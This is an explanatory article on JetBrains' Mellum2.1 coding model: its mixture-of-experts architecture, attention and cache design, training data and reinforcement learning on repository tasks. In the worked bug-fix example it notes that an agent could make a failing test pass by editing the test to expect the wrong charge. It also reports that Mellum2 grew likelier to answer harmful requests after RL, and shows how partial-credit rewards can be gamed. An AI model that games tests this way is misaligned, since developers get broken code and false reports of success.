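# Mellum2.1: JetBrains' open model for coding agents

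## What JetBrains released in October 2026

JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, released Mellum2.1, a language model for programming work, on 8 October 2026. The model has 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses about 2.5 billion of them on any one piece of text. Anyone may download it from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and run, alter or redistribute it under the Apache 2.0 licence. JetBrains is best known for IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing Java code, and the programming language Kotlin. JetBrains says on its website that more than 15 million developers use its products.

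JetBrains' main claim for Mellum2.1 is that it can work inside a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. In its release announcement, *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026), JetBrains concedes that the previous version, Mellum2, was fast but could not do this as well as it wanted. It says Mellum2.1 explores a codebase, edits files and checks its own changes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports a more specific example from JetBrains, in which the model finds out why a test is failing, drafts a fix and verifies the result.

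Mellum2.1 probably differs from Mellum2 only in degree. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) had already described Mellum2 as a full coding assistant that plans and carries out work in several steps. They had also trained it on recorded runs that show how to navigate a codebase, plan a series of edits and verify intermediate results, which covers all three activities named in the October announcement. The new claim is about how well Mellum2.1 does them.

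### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Mellum2 has a vocabulary of 98,304 tokens, which JetBrains designed to cover programming languages and technical terms well. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Mellum2.1 is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer holds many small networks and sends each token through only a few. As a result, it uses only about a fifth of its parameters, the numbers in that computation, for each token.

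Training has two parts, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text. For Mellum2, that text was about 10.6 trillion tokens of web pages, source code and mathematics. A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training covers all later training. Its methods include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts.

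In early post-training runs, Mellum2 repeatedly identified itself as an assistant developed by Google, although Kojic and colleagues had used no Google model to generate training data. They fixed this by adding a small set of dialogues in which the model gives its correct name, included three times in the training mix.

JetBrains kept Mellum2's architecture for Mellum2.1 but changed the post-training. Reinforcement learning, a short final stage for Mellum2, became the main part of the work.

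Mellum2.1 is an open-weight model, which means its trained parameters (the "weights") are public and a company can run it on its own machines without sending anything to JetBrains. The training data of an open-weight model isn't necessarily public. For Mellum2, JetBrains released several sets of parameters and described the training data by category, but did not publish the full collection. In a separate summary of the training content, JetBrains states that it used no data from people's interactions with the model or with its other products.

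### From code completion to coding agents

The first Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a much narrower job. It completed code, suggesting the grey text that appears in an editor while a programmer types. JetBrains ran it as a cloud service for its own editors before releasing the weights on 30 April 2025. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) describe designing it mainly for speed, with a target of answering 90% of requests within half a second. They trained it on about 4 trillion tokens. AlternativeTo's *JetBrains has open-sourced Mellum, its AI code generation model* puts this at about 120 billion lines of code. The service reached hundreds of thousands of developers.

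Mellum2 followed on 1 June 2026 (JetBrains, *Introducing Mellum2*, 2026). It had three times as many total parameters and handled conversation as well as code, though not images. JetBrains published two finished versions, an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that first writes out its reasoning. JetBrains' proposed uses included choosing which model should handle a request, summarizing documents retrieved by a search, and doing small jobs for a larger system.

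The October model, Mellum2.1, belongs to the reasoning line. In late November JetBrains added a version without written reasoning, Mellum2.1 Instruct. According to AlternativeTo's *JetBrains releases Mellum2.1 Instruct* (2026), users who run models on their own computers had asked for a more concise model. JetBrains offers Instruct for small fixes, commands and questions about code, where written reasoning adds delay without improving the answer. It recommends the October model for hard algorithmic and mathematical problems.

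### Why a toolmaker trains small models

JetBrains' reasons for training its own models, rather than relying entirely on other companies', go back to code completion. Pavlichenko and colleagues give three. Many open models had licences that complicated redistribution or commercial use. Large chat models were slow and expensive to serve, and often ignored the code below the cursor, which is important when the task is to fill a gap in the middle of a file. Finally, a company that builds on someone else's model may not know what it was trained on or when its behaviour will change.

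JetBrains calls its alternative a "focal model". *Mellum Goes Open Source* (2025) defines the term as a model that excels in one area, and the first Mellum fitted that definition closely. Mellum2 fits it much less closely, since its technical report calls it a general-purpose model with a specialism in software engineering. By June 2026 the term's meaning had shifted, and *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* describes focal models as fast components that handle the frequent, repetitive steps in an AI system, while frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, keep extending what is possible. The trade site Techzine also described the release as a component that works alongside large models and does not replace them.

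Cost is a large part of the argument. JetBrains' own spending on AI rose about tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to *JetBrains annonce la disponibilité de Air Governance*, a French version of a product announcement. Privacy is another part. When promoting Junie Local, an offline version of its coding agent, JetBrains argued that privacy alone would justify the switch for some teams.

The company also has a commercial interest in customers using many models, because it sells software for managing agents from several suppliers. *JetBrains présente JetBrains Air*, on the September launch of that product line, says it was founded on the conviction that no single model or agent will suit every task. That could still be true, but the case for a small model depends on how many steps in real programming work are easy enough for it, because a failed attempt wastes time and a larger model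 may then have to repeat the job.

Mellum2.1 is small. *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), published by the AI company Poolside in July, lists the open-weight Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for each token. That is more than 200 times Mellum2.1's total parameters and 20 times its active ones. The strongest public models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. JetBrains instead compared Mellum2.1 with two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Competition among small models is also moving quickly. Six weeks after Mellum2.1, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) introduced an open model with about 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that also accepts images.

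### One failing test, step by step

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until a task is done. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the instructions, describes the available tools, runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. One of the shop's automated tests, which are small programs that check the main program's behaviour, covers an order of exactly 50 euros. The test fails, and a developer asks the agent to fix the bug. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model first replies with a command to run the failing test. The harness runs it and returns an error showing that the delivery charge was 4.90 euros instead of 0.

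Next the model writes a search for the function that calculates delivery charges. The harness returns a file name, and the model writes a request to read the file. The relevant line waives the charge when the total is *greater than* 50, but it should say "greater than or equal to". The model writes an edit that adds the missing equals sign, then writes a request to rerun the test, which passes. A careful agent then runs the shop's other tests in case other code relied on the old behaviour, and tells the developer what was wrong and what it changed.

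That makes seven replies from the model to repair one character. Each depends on the result of the one before, so the delays add up and a fast model has an advantage. Each step also adds text such as error messages and file contents to the record, and the whole record has to fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once. For Mellum2, Kojic and colleagues extended that limit from 8,192 tokens to 131,072.

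A passing test does not prove that the repair was right. The agent could also have made the test pass by changing it to expect a charge of 4.90, and nothing in the loop prevents that.

The developer doesn't have to use Mellum2.1 directly. A larger agent running on a frontier model might find the failing test while rebuilding the shop's checkout page. It can hand the problem to a sub-agent, a separate model run that handles one bounded part of the task and reports back. If Mellum2.1 is the sub-agent's model, the more expensive frontier model receives a short report and doesn't have to process the search results or the file. JetBrains means this arrangement when it calls Mellum2.1 a worker inside agent systems.

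Some companies have reason to run coding agents entirely on their own systems. *WhoBrokeMyTest* (2025) describes an agent at Siemens that analyses test failures in the company's proprietary code. The agent runs only on Siemens' internal network and makes no calls to outside services, so it cannot use a model that is available only through the supplier's servers. An open-weight model can run on the internal network, so it is an option if it is good enough at the work.

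### What JetBrains has published

Mellum2 is better documented than Mellum2.1. It has a full technical report, which describes the alternatives JetBrains tried, what the training data contained, the training settings and the benchmark results. Mellum2.1 has an announcement with charts, and it also has a model card, the short document that accompanies a set of published weights. Nearly all of this material comes from JetBrains, including the scores for competing models, which the company says it obtained with the same evaluation setup it used for its own. The press coverage mostly repeats the company's account.

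The weights are public, so outsiders can run the model and test these claims. Mellum2.1 has the same architecture as Mellum2, so the Mellum2 report is still a good description of how it is built. The report is much less useful for predicting how the new model behaves in a repository, because that depends on post-training JetBrains did after publishing the report.

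## How the architecture was chosen

Kojic and colleagues chose Mellum2's architecture, which Mellum2.1 keeps, by setting a target speed and then looking for the best model that could run that fast. The target was the speed of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, running on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), with 80 GB of memory. JetBrains intended Mellum2 for its editors, where programmers wait for each reply, so a better but much slower model would have been of little use.

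Engineers can measure a design's speed without training it first, because speed depends mostly on the model's shape, such as the number and width of its layers, and hardly at all on what the model has learned. To compare quality, they have to train each candidate for a while and then test it. Kojic and colleagues charted the speed of many shapes, with lines marking those as fast as Qwen2.5-7B. For quality, they mostly say which option was better without giving scores.

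JetBrains also kept the model's main dimensions to multiples of 128, because GPUs can take up to twice as long with other sizes.

### How a token passes through the experts

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of 2,304 numbers. The vector passes through 28 layers. In each layer, a component called attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then the experts process each token separately.

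A layer has 64 experts. A router multiplies the token's vector by a grid of learned numbers to get a score for each expert, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest probabilities and skips the other 56. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the model, the layer then rescales the eight probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, if one expert has a probability of 0.12 and the eight together have 0.60, that expert's weight becomes 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20.

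Each of the eight experts computes a new vector from the token's vector. The layer multiplies each result by the expert's weight, adds up the eight results and adds the total to the token's vector. If *x* is the incoming vector, *T* the set of eight chosen experts, *p* their probabilities and *E* the computation each expert performs, the total is:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j} \, E_i(x)$$

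The next layer has its own router and its own 64 experts, so the process repeats. Neighbouring tokens in a line of code can pass through quite different parts of the model. All the experts have to stay in memory, though, because the router could pick any of them for the next token.

Early in training, a few experts can get slightly better than the rest. The router then sends them more tokens, so they improve further while the others learn little. To prevent this, Kojic and colleagues added a small penalty for uneven use of the experts. They also considered a newer method that needs no penalty, and in short trials it spread tokens across the experts at least as well. They kept the penalty because the main open-source programs for running models already supported a design that used it, which made Mellum2 easy for other people to run.

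### Where the 12 billion parameters are

JetBrains' *Mellum2 Base*, the model card for the pre-trained version, lists the dimensions needed to check the headline figures. Each expert consists of three 2,304-by-896 matrices, or about 6.19 million parameters. Each of the 28 layers has 64 experts, for a total of 1,792.

The attention part of a layer is larger than any single expert. It has 32 query heads and 4 key-value heads (explained below), each 128 numbers wide. The queries and the step that combines the heads' results each use a grid of 2,304 by 4,096. The keys and the values each use a grid of 2,304 by 512. These four grids contain 21.2 million parameters per layer.

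Finally, the model has two tables with a row for each of the 98,304 tokens in its vocabulary. One turns incoming tokens into vectors, and the other turns the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next token.

| Part | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28 layers × 64 stored, or 8 active, × 6.19 million | 11.10 | 1.39 |
| Attention | 28 layers × 21.2 million | 0.59 | 0.59 |
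| Routers | 28 layers × 2,304 × 64 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2 × 98,304 × 2,304 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | | 12.15 | 2.44 |

The totals leave out only some very small components and the extra prediction layer described below. That layer would add about 0.07 billion active parameters if it has the same structure as the others, which may explain JetBrains' figure of 2.5 billion. Experts account for more than 90% of the stored parameters but only a little over half of the active ones. Attention and the vocabulary tables run in full for every token, which limits how much computation can be saved by using fewer experts.

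### Dense or sparse

In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. Kojic and colleagues first looked for a dense model that was better than Qwen2.5-7B and just as fast. They tried between 24 and 40 layers, with widths from 2,304 to 4,096. The deeper models were slow because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Wider models with fewer layers ran faster, but none consistently beat Qwen2.5-7B on the benchmarks.

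A mixture of experts gave Kojic and colleagues more parameters at the same speed. When a GPU generates text for a single user, it spends much of its time reading parameters from memory, and in a mixture of experts, it reads only the active parameters. They scaled down an existing Alibaba model of this type, Qwen3-30B-A3B, until it fitted on one H100. Memory limited them to 64 experts per layer and fewer than 18 billion parameters. They found that a model with eight active experts could have up to about 15 billion parameters and still match Qwen2.5-7B's latency. The final model has 12 billion parameters.

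They then varied the number of active experts. Using two instead of eight cut latency by a factor of about 1.5, but quality was substantially worse. In the final model, two experts would mean about 1.4 billion active parameters instead of 2.4 billion. Kojic and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that small models lose more quality than large ones when very few experts are active, and their result fits that.

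Two variations on the design failed. Some mixture-of-experts models have a shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts the router picks. It is meant to learn what all tokens have in common so that the other experts can specialize. In Mellum2's trials, a shared expert slowed the model down and brought no measurable gain in quality. Replacing some of the expert layers with ordinary dense ones also slowed the model down, without improving quality enough to justify it.

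Kojic and colleagues rejected the dense designs because they didn't consistently beat Qwen2.5-7B, but the finished Mellum2 didn't either. After pre-training, it scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on 7 of the 18 benchmarks they reported and lower on the other 11. It led by almost 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and trailed by 14 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The two models were trained on different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the architecture. That would require training an equally fast dense model on all of Mellum2's data, which would have been very expensive.

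### Attention and the KV cache

Attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For each token, a layer computes vectors called queries, keys and values. It compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to the new token's vector. Each layer of Mellum2 has 32 query heads, which make these comparisons in parallel.

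The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. Each request has its own cache, which grows with the text. The GPU has to read the cache for every new token, and when a server handles many requests at once, their caches have to share limited memory.

Letting several query heads share the same keys and values shrinks the cache. Mellum2's 32 query heads share four sets, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would be if every head had its own. Kojic and colleagues also tested two sets, which lowered quality too much, and eight, which made the server produce far fewer tokens per second under heavy load. The number of sets made almost no difference to speed when the server handled one request at a time. An older comparison shows that the effect under load can be large. Qwen2.5-7B, which has four sets, serves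 roughly as many tokens as the first Mellum, which has eight but is only a little over half as big.

JetBrains also tried multi-head latent attention, a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that compresses the stored keys and values. A dense model using it could have about 5.5 billion parameters at the target speed, but the gain in quality was too small to justify more complicated training. The test was not entirely fair, because the software JetBrains used to run its models supported only one level of compression, which was too weak to save much memory in a model of this size.

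Mellum2 saves most of its cache memory with a sliding window. In three of every four layers, a token can draw directly on only the latest 1,024 tokens. The remaining seven layers use full attention, so a token can draw on all the text before it. In trials, a window of 1,024 tokens gave better quality than one of 512. With sliding windows, mixture-of-experts models also processed twice as much text as Qwen2.5-7B at about the same latency.

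In each layer, the key-value cache stores four keys and four values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. That makes 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 bytes at 16-bit precision. At the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, a full-attention layer needs about 268 MB. If all 28 layers used full attention, the cache would take up 7.5 GB.

In Mellum2, the seven full-attention layers need 1.88 GB. The other 21 layers each store keys and values for only 1,024 tokens, so together they add 0.04 GB. If the software deletes keys and values once they leave the window, the total is about 1.9 GB, roughly a quarter of what 28 full-attention layers would need.

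The saving is much smaller for code completion. In JetBrains' editors, an average completion request has 2,304 tokens of input and 256 of output. At that length, the cache takes about 81 MB with sliding windows and 147 MB without them. Both are small next to the roughly 24 GB that the model's parameters need at the same precision. Sliding windows save much more memory for an agent that fills the whole context than for the editor requests JetBrains was designing for.

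### An extra prediction layer

During pre-training, Mellum2 had an additional layer that predicted the token after next. Training reduces the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability. Mellum2's training multiplied the extra layer's loss by 0.1 and added it to the main loss, so that predicting the next token remained the priority. This method, called multi-token prediction, is meant to make the rest of the model produce vectors that are useful for predicting both tokens. The extra layer can be removed after training, or kept because it can help the finished model generate text faster.

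Kojic and colleagues tested the method on a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on 105 billion tokens, once with the extra layer and once without. The layer added 7% to the training time and left the main loss nearly unchanged. The model's HumanEval score rose from 20.7% without the layer to 31.1% with it. Eight of the 14 benchmark results improved, one stayed the same and five fell, by 1.5 points at most.

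The HumanEval gain is probably less impressive than it looks. It amounts to 51 solved problems instead of 34, and with so few problems, some of the difference could be chance. The score did not change on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and it fell by half a point on a version of MBPP with stricter checks.

The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, have a similar problem. The score rose from 37.5% to 41.1% on one version of the test but fell from 38.7% to 38.3% on a second, which appears to score the model on the text of each answer instead of its letter. A multiple-choice test about code shows the same pattern. The extra layer may have helped the model learn sooner how to answer multiple-choice questions, without adding much to what it knew. Still, the layer increased training time by only 7%, and it also speeds up the finished model.

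### Pre-training

Mellum2 was trained on 10.65 trillion tokens in three phases. Source code rose from 23% of the text in the first phase to 42% in the second and 59% in the third, while the share of web pages and general knowledge fell from 70% to 23%. Kojic and colleagues saved their best material for the later phases because data quality affects a model most near the end of training, when each example changes the parameters less and less. High-quality text is scarce, so they trained the model on the raw code collection three times. They used no dataset more than four times because they found that repetition stopped helping at that point. For part of the training, they also had the model fill in a missing middle section of a document, as it would when completing code in an editor. The model processed at most 8,192 tokens at a time during these phases, and a later stage raised the limit to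 131,072.

### Extending the context

The model tracks position by rotating each query and key by angles that depend on where the token is, so comparing two tokens also takes account of the distance between them. This causes a problem with longer texts if a model has trained only on short ones, because large distances produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training. YaRN rescales the angles so that the combinations are closer to those in training.

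Kojic and colleagues applied YaRN only to the seven full-attention layers, following similar approaches in other open models. The sliding-window layers never handle distances of more than 1,024 tokens, so they didn't need adjusting. The researchers tested this choice on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text. With about 64,000 tokens of text, the model scored 0.64 out of 1. It scored 0.52 with a simpler adjustment to all the layers and 0.33 with no adjustment.

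These scores understate what the model could do. On some tasks it responded to a question by writing more questions, as purely pre-trained models often do, and the scoring program marked all of these responses wrong. Kojic and colleagues use the scores to rank the three methods, which seems reasonable because all three had the same problem.

After only about 30 billion tokens of training on longer texts, the model's scores were within roughly one point of their final level. The team continued to 117 billion because the routers were still adjusting to the longer texts. Changing the training data made little difference, though one mixture that had worked well for OLMo 3, another open model, lowered Mellum2's scores by two to three points.

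The extra data included some recorded agent runs, which are naturally long, and examples of completing one file using related files from the same repository. Both are closer to a coding agent's work than RULER's artificial tasks are. A model that can find a sentence hidden in a long text may still fail to detect that an error message contradicts text from 50,000 tokens earlier.

### Short trials and short requests

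The architecture comparisons are limited evidence about Mellum2.1, mainly because the trials were short and came before any reinforcement learning. The multi-token prediction trial used 105 billion tokens, about 1% of what Mellum2 was eventually trained on, and a design that is ahead at that point may not stay ahead. The models were also still weak. The better of the two solved fewer than a third of HumanEval's short problems, so testing it on bug repair in a real repository would have revealed very little. Reinforcement learning is the main part of Mellum2.1's post-training, and the trials can't show whether another architecture would have gained more from it.

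The other limit is the intended workload, which Kojic and colleagues describe as mainly short requests inside an editor, handled one at a time. The choice of four key-value sets is an exception, since it matters mainly when a server is busy. But JetBrains was already promoting Mellum2 for sub-agents at launch, and an agent's record can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

This difference probably mattered most when the team considered hybrid attention. They built models that replaced ordinary attention with a method called Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each token, so its memory use does not grow with the text. Kojic and colleagues acknowledge that this is very attractive for long texts and busy servers. But every hybrid they tested was substantially slower on short requests, partly because updating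 the summary takes more computation and because the software for it was less mature. They rejected the design for Mellum2 but plan to return to it.

The choice is less obvious for an agent. The memory savings would be similar, since both designs keep full attention in a quarter of the layers, and those layers account for nearly all of the cache in a long session. The other layers in a hybrid have a compressed summary of everything so far, while those in Mellum2.1 can draw directly on only the latest 1,024 tokens, less than 1% of a full context. Older information can still reach these layers indirectly, through the seven full-attention layers and through nearby tokens whose representations already include some of it.

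That may well be enough. Much of an agent's work depends on recent text, such as the latest error message, and full attention lets the model retrieve an older file when necessary. But none of the published architecture comparisons tested repository work, so they don't show whether a hybrid would have made a better coding agent.

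## How reinforcement learning taught the model to work in a repository

Mellum2.1 kept Mellum2's architecture, so any improvement in repository work must come from post-training. The most useful documented starting point is the recipe for Mellum2's Thinking variant, which, like Mellum2.1, reasons before it answers.

### Learning from recorded examples

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Each contains a user's request, the assistant's replies and, for agent runs, the tool calls and their results. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the tokens in the example replies. The requests and tool results serve only as context.

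Kojic and colleagues trained the Thinking variant on the final reply of each conversation and the reasoning behind it. They also cut longer conversations off at different replies to get up to five training examples from each, so the model learned from at most five replies in a recorded agent run of 40. The Instruct variant learned from every reply, but without the reasoning.

Recorded runs cover only the situations that the recorded agent encountered. A small model makes different mistakes. It may edit the wrong file, misread the resulting error and end up in a situation the recordings don't cover. Kojic and colleagues included examples of recovering from tool errors, which should help with some of these cases. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including the bad ones.

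### Sixteen attempts at one task

Kojic and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a program could check. The main alternative is to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, but they worried that its errors would misdirect the training. Some scores still came from a language model, which graded free-form answers.

The algorithm is a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. The model makes 16 separate attempts at each task. They differ because the software chooses tokens partly at random. Each attempt receives a reward, and the algorithm compares it with the average reward of the other 15. The difference is called the advantage. If *R* is the reward and *G* the number of attempts, the advantage of attempt *i* is:

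$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose a bug repair earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and 4 of the 16 attempts pass. For a passing attempt, 3 of the other 15 passed, so their average reward is 0.2 and the attempt's advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For a failing attempt, 4 of the other 15 passed, so their average reward is about 0.27 and the attempt's advantage is about −0.27. Training makes the tokens in the four passing attempts more likely and those in the twelve failing ones less likely.

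The advantages depend on how many attempts pass:

| Passing attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +0.80 | −0.27 |
| 8 | +0.53 | −0.53 |
| 15 | +0.07 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

When a task's 16 attempts include a rare success or failure, that attempt has a large effect on what the model learns. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

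This makes task difficulty a practical problem. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in about 19% of groups. If it solves the task 1% of the time, they will all fail in about 85% of groups, and each of those groups still requires 16 full attempts. Kojic and colleagues therefore started about one and a half times as many tasks as they needed for each training step and discarded the groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. This leaves enough groups as long as no more than about a third are discarded.

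GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. This gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt had the same result. Kojic and colleagues left out that step, as several other recent projects have.

### From advantages to new parameters

The training software turns the advantages into a loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. With Mellum2's settings filled in, the loss is:

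$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,t} M(\rho_{i,t}) \, \min\big( r_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, A_i \big)$$

The sum runs over every token *t* that the model wrote in every attempt *i*, and *N* is the total number of those tokens.

The ratio *r* is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability before the training step. Clipping limits how far one step can move this ratio. In a passing attempt, the formula stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than before the step, and in a failing attempt it stops lowering the probability once it is 20% lower. For a token that started at 0.10, these limits are 0.128 and 0.08. The upper limit is wider so that the model can pick up successful choices faster than it drops unsuccessful ones.

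The other ratio, *ρ*, deals with a problem that is worse in mixture-of-experts models. One copy of the model generates the attempts and another, on different GPUs, does the training. Even with identical parameters, the two copies can disagree about how likely a token was, mainly because tiny numerical differences can lead a router to pick a different expert. The architecture trials would not have exposed this drawback of using experts. *ρ* is the training copy's probability for a token divided by the generating copy's. If those probabilities are 0.12 and 0.30, the ratio is 0.4. Mellum2's training ignores any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5, so it would ignore this one. For tokens inside that range, *M* multiplies their contribution by the ratio.

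The advantage has no subscript for the token, so every token in an attempt gets the same one. An agent may find the right file, read the right function and then write a bad edit. If the attempt fails, training discourages the good search along with the bad edit. Over many attempts this partly averages out, since good searches appear more often in successful attempts, but it does so slowly when an attempt has dozens of steps and only one score at the end. *SWE-MILE* (2026) addresses this by giving credit for milestones along the way.

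GRPO originally included a term that kept the model close to its starting point. Kojic and colleagues dropped it, as other large open projects have. Without it, behaviour that the reward doesn't measure can drift, and Mellum2 did become more likely to answer harmful requests after this stage.

### What Mellum2 practised

The Thinking variant had a pool of about 259,000 tasks but trained for only 100 steps. Each step used 256 tasks, for a total of 25,600, so at least 90% of the pool never contributed to an update. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, rose gradually over the first 50 steps and reached its full value halfway through the run.

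Mathematics made up 28% of the pool, code 22% and following precise instructions 21%. The rest was logic puzzles, tool use and knowledge questions. Some of the code tasks were competition problems. JetBrains wrote others in twelve languages, including debugging from an error report and writing tests. In the tool-use tasks, the model chose functions to call or acted as an office assistant with a calendar and email. A program checked whether the calendar and other records ended up correct.

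Kojic and colleagues list no task that involved repairing a bug in an existing repository. Each attempt was limited to 10 turns and 40,960 tokens, which would have made such tasks difficult anyway. Even the one-character repair to the shop's delivery charge took seven replies. Attempts that exceeded the token limit did not count towards the loss.

Real bugs take far longer to fix. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), Mohsin, Kim and colleagues ran an agent once on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects. The agent took about 83 steps per issue (41,332 in total). Mellum2's training had included recordings of repository work, but the model had never attempted tasks of anything like that length itself during training. Kojic and colleagues listed direct training on repository tasks first among their next steps.

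### Thousands of environments, millions of sandboxes

JetBrains spent a summer mainly on reinforcement learning for Mellum2.1. It added tasks in software engineering, science, tool use, mathematics and competitive programming, some from open datasets and some of its own. The company ran thousands of environments on its own infrastructure and started millions of sandboxes.

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes what an environment for repository work usually contains: a reported issue, a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, a reference solution, an installed copy of the project and its dependencies, and scripts that run the tests and compute a score. A sandbox is one isolated, running copy of this environment. Each attempt needs its own sandbox because the agent edits files and runs programs, and those changes would interfere with the next attempt.

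JetBrains' figures work out to very roughly a thousand sandboxes per environment, which would be enough for about 60 groups of 16 attempts. The model could have returned to the same bug far fewer times than that, because an environment may hold several tasks and some sandboxes were probably used for filtering.

Developers have found several ways to make such tasks in bulk. According to *SWE-MILE*, SWE-Gym turned real GitHub issues into runnable environments, R2E-Gym generated tasks and tests automatically, and SWE-smith inserted bugs into working code to produce tens of thousands of tasks. JetBrains doesn't name the open datasets it used.

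Getting an unfamiliar project to install and run can be hard. *Machine Learning Research Division*, a JetBrains web page, describes EnvBench, a benchmark for systems that do this automatically. It covers more than 300 Python repositories and more than 600 in Java and related languages, chosen because a simple installation script fails on them. The researchers also trained a model based on Qwen3-8B to set up projects. The October announcement doesn't mention either project, but they show that JetBrains had been working on one of the main obstacles to this kind of training.

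JetBrains filtered out tasks with broken tests, tasks whose answers no program could check, and tasks that were too easy or impossible for the model. When every attempt at a task passes or every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Broken tests are harmful because a correct repair that fails the test gets a negative advantage if another attempt passes.

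JetBrains doesn't explain how it caught broken tests or estimated the difficulty of tasks. A developer could catch many broken tests by checking that the reference solution passes, and could estimate difficulty by letting the model try each task several times. Filtering for difficulty goes out of date as the model improves, because tasks become easier for it and it can solve some that were previously impossible.

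Infrastructure problems can also cause false failures. The model shouldn't lose reward because a sandbox crashed. Mellum2's scoring system already gave zero to an answer it couldn't score but tried again when the scoring service itself had failed. Infrastructure failures must be common with many thousands of sandboxes running real projects.

### The figures published in November

According to AlternativeTo, a single training run for Mellum2.1 Instruct, the version without written reasoning, collected about half a million trajectories, with 10,000 sandboxes running at once, and rewarded the model only when hidden tests passed. JetBrains' October announcement gives only the broad counts above, so the reasoning model's run may have been larger or smaller.

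Mellum2.1 made about half a million attempts in training, compared with about two million for Mellum2's Instruct variant, which trained for 500 steps with 4,096 attempts in each. But Mellum2.1's attempts were longer. Answering a mathematics problem takes one reply, or a few if the model uses a calculator, while repairing a bug can take dozens of commands, some of which run a project's entire test suite. JetBrains used Nvidia's NeMo RL and Megatron-Bridge libraries to train both generations.

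The reward changed for at least some tasks. On JetBrains' own coding tasks for Mellum2, the reward was the share of tests that passed. This gives a model partial credit, which is useful when it rarely solves a whole task, but it works badly in a repository. If a project has 1,000 tests and the bug breaks one of them, an agent that does nothing scores 0.999.

Rewarding only a complete pass avoids that problem but gives the model less to learn from. JetBrains' research page says that test-based rewards are almost binary in practice, which can complicate training. It lists two other weaknesses: test suites for large repositories can be slow and expensive to run, and passing them does not guarantee correct code. The company's researchers report that other signals, such as whether the code compiles, were also effective in their experiments, but nothing published about Mellum2.1 suggests that JetBrains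 used them to train the model.

### Repository training in other models

JetBrains ran many experiments on methods and data for Mellum2.1 and says it kept what worked, but it hasn't published the experiments. Comparing Mellum2.1 with Mellum2 can't separate the effect of repository training from that of new data, better filtering or more training steps. Studies of other models give a better idea of what repository training can do.

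Mohsin and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which is also a mixture of experts and has about 3 billion active parameters, close to Mellum2.1's 2.5 billion. They used 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified for training and the other 270 for testing. Before training, the model solved 31.9% of the test issues on its first attempt. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 35.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.0%.

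The model in this study had to write a test as well as a repair, and it earned extra reward if its test caught deliberately faulty versions of the code. Mellum2.1 Instruct reportedly earned a reward only for passing hidden tests, so the study's gain is not a reliable guide to how much that simpler reward improved Mellum2.1 Instruct.

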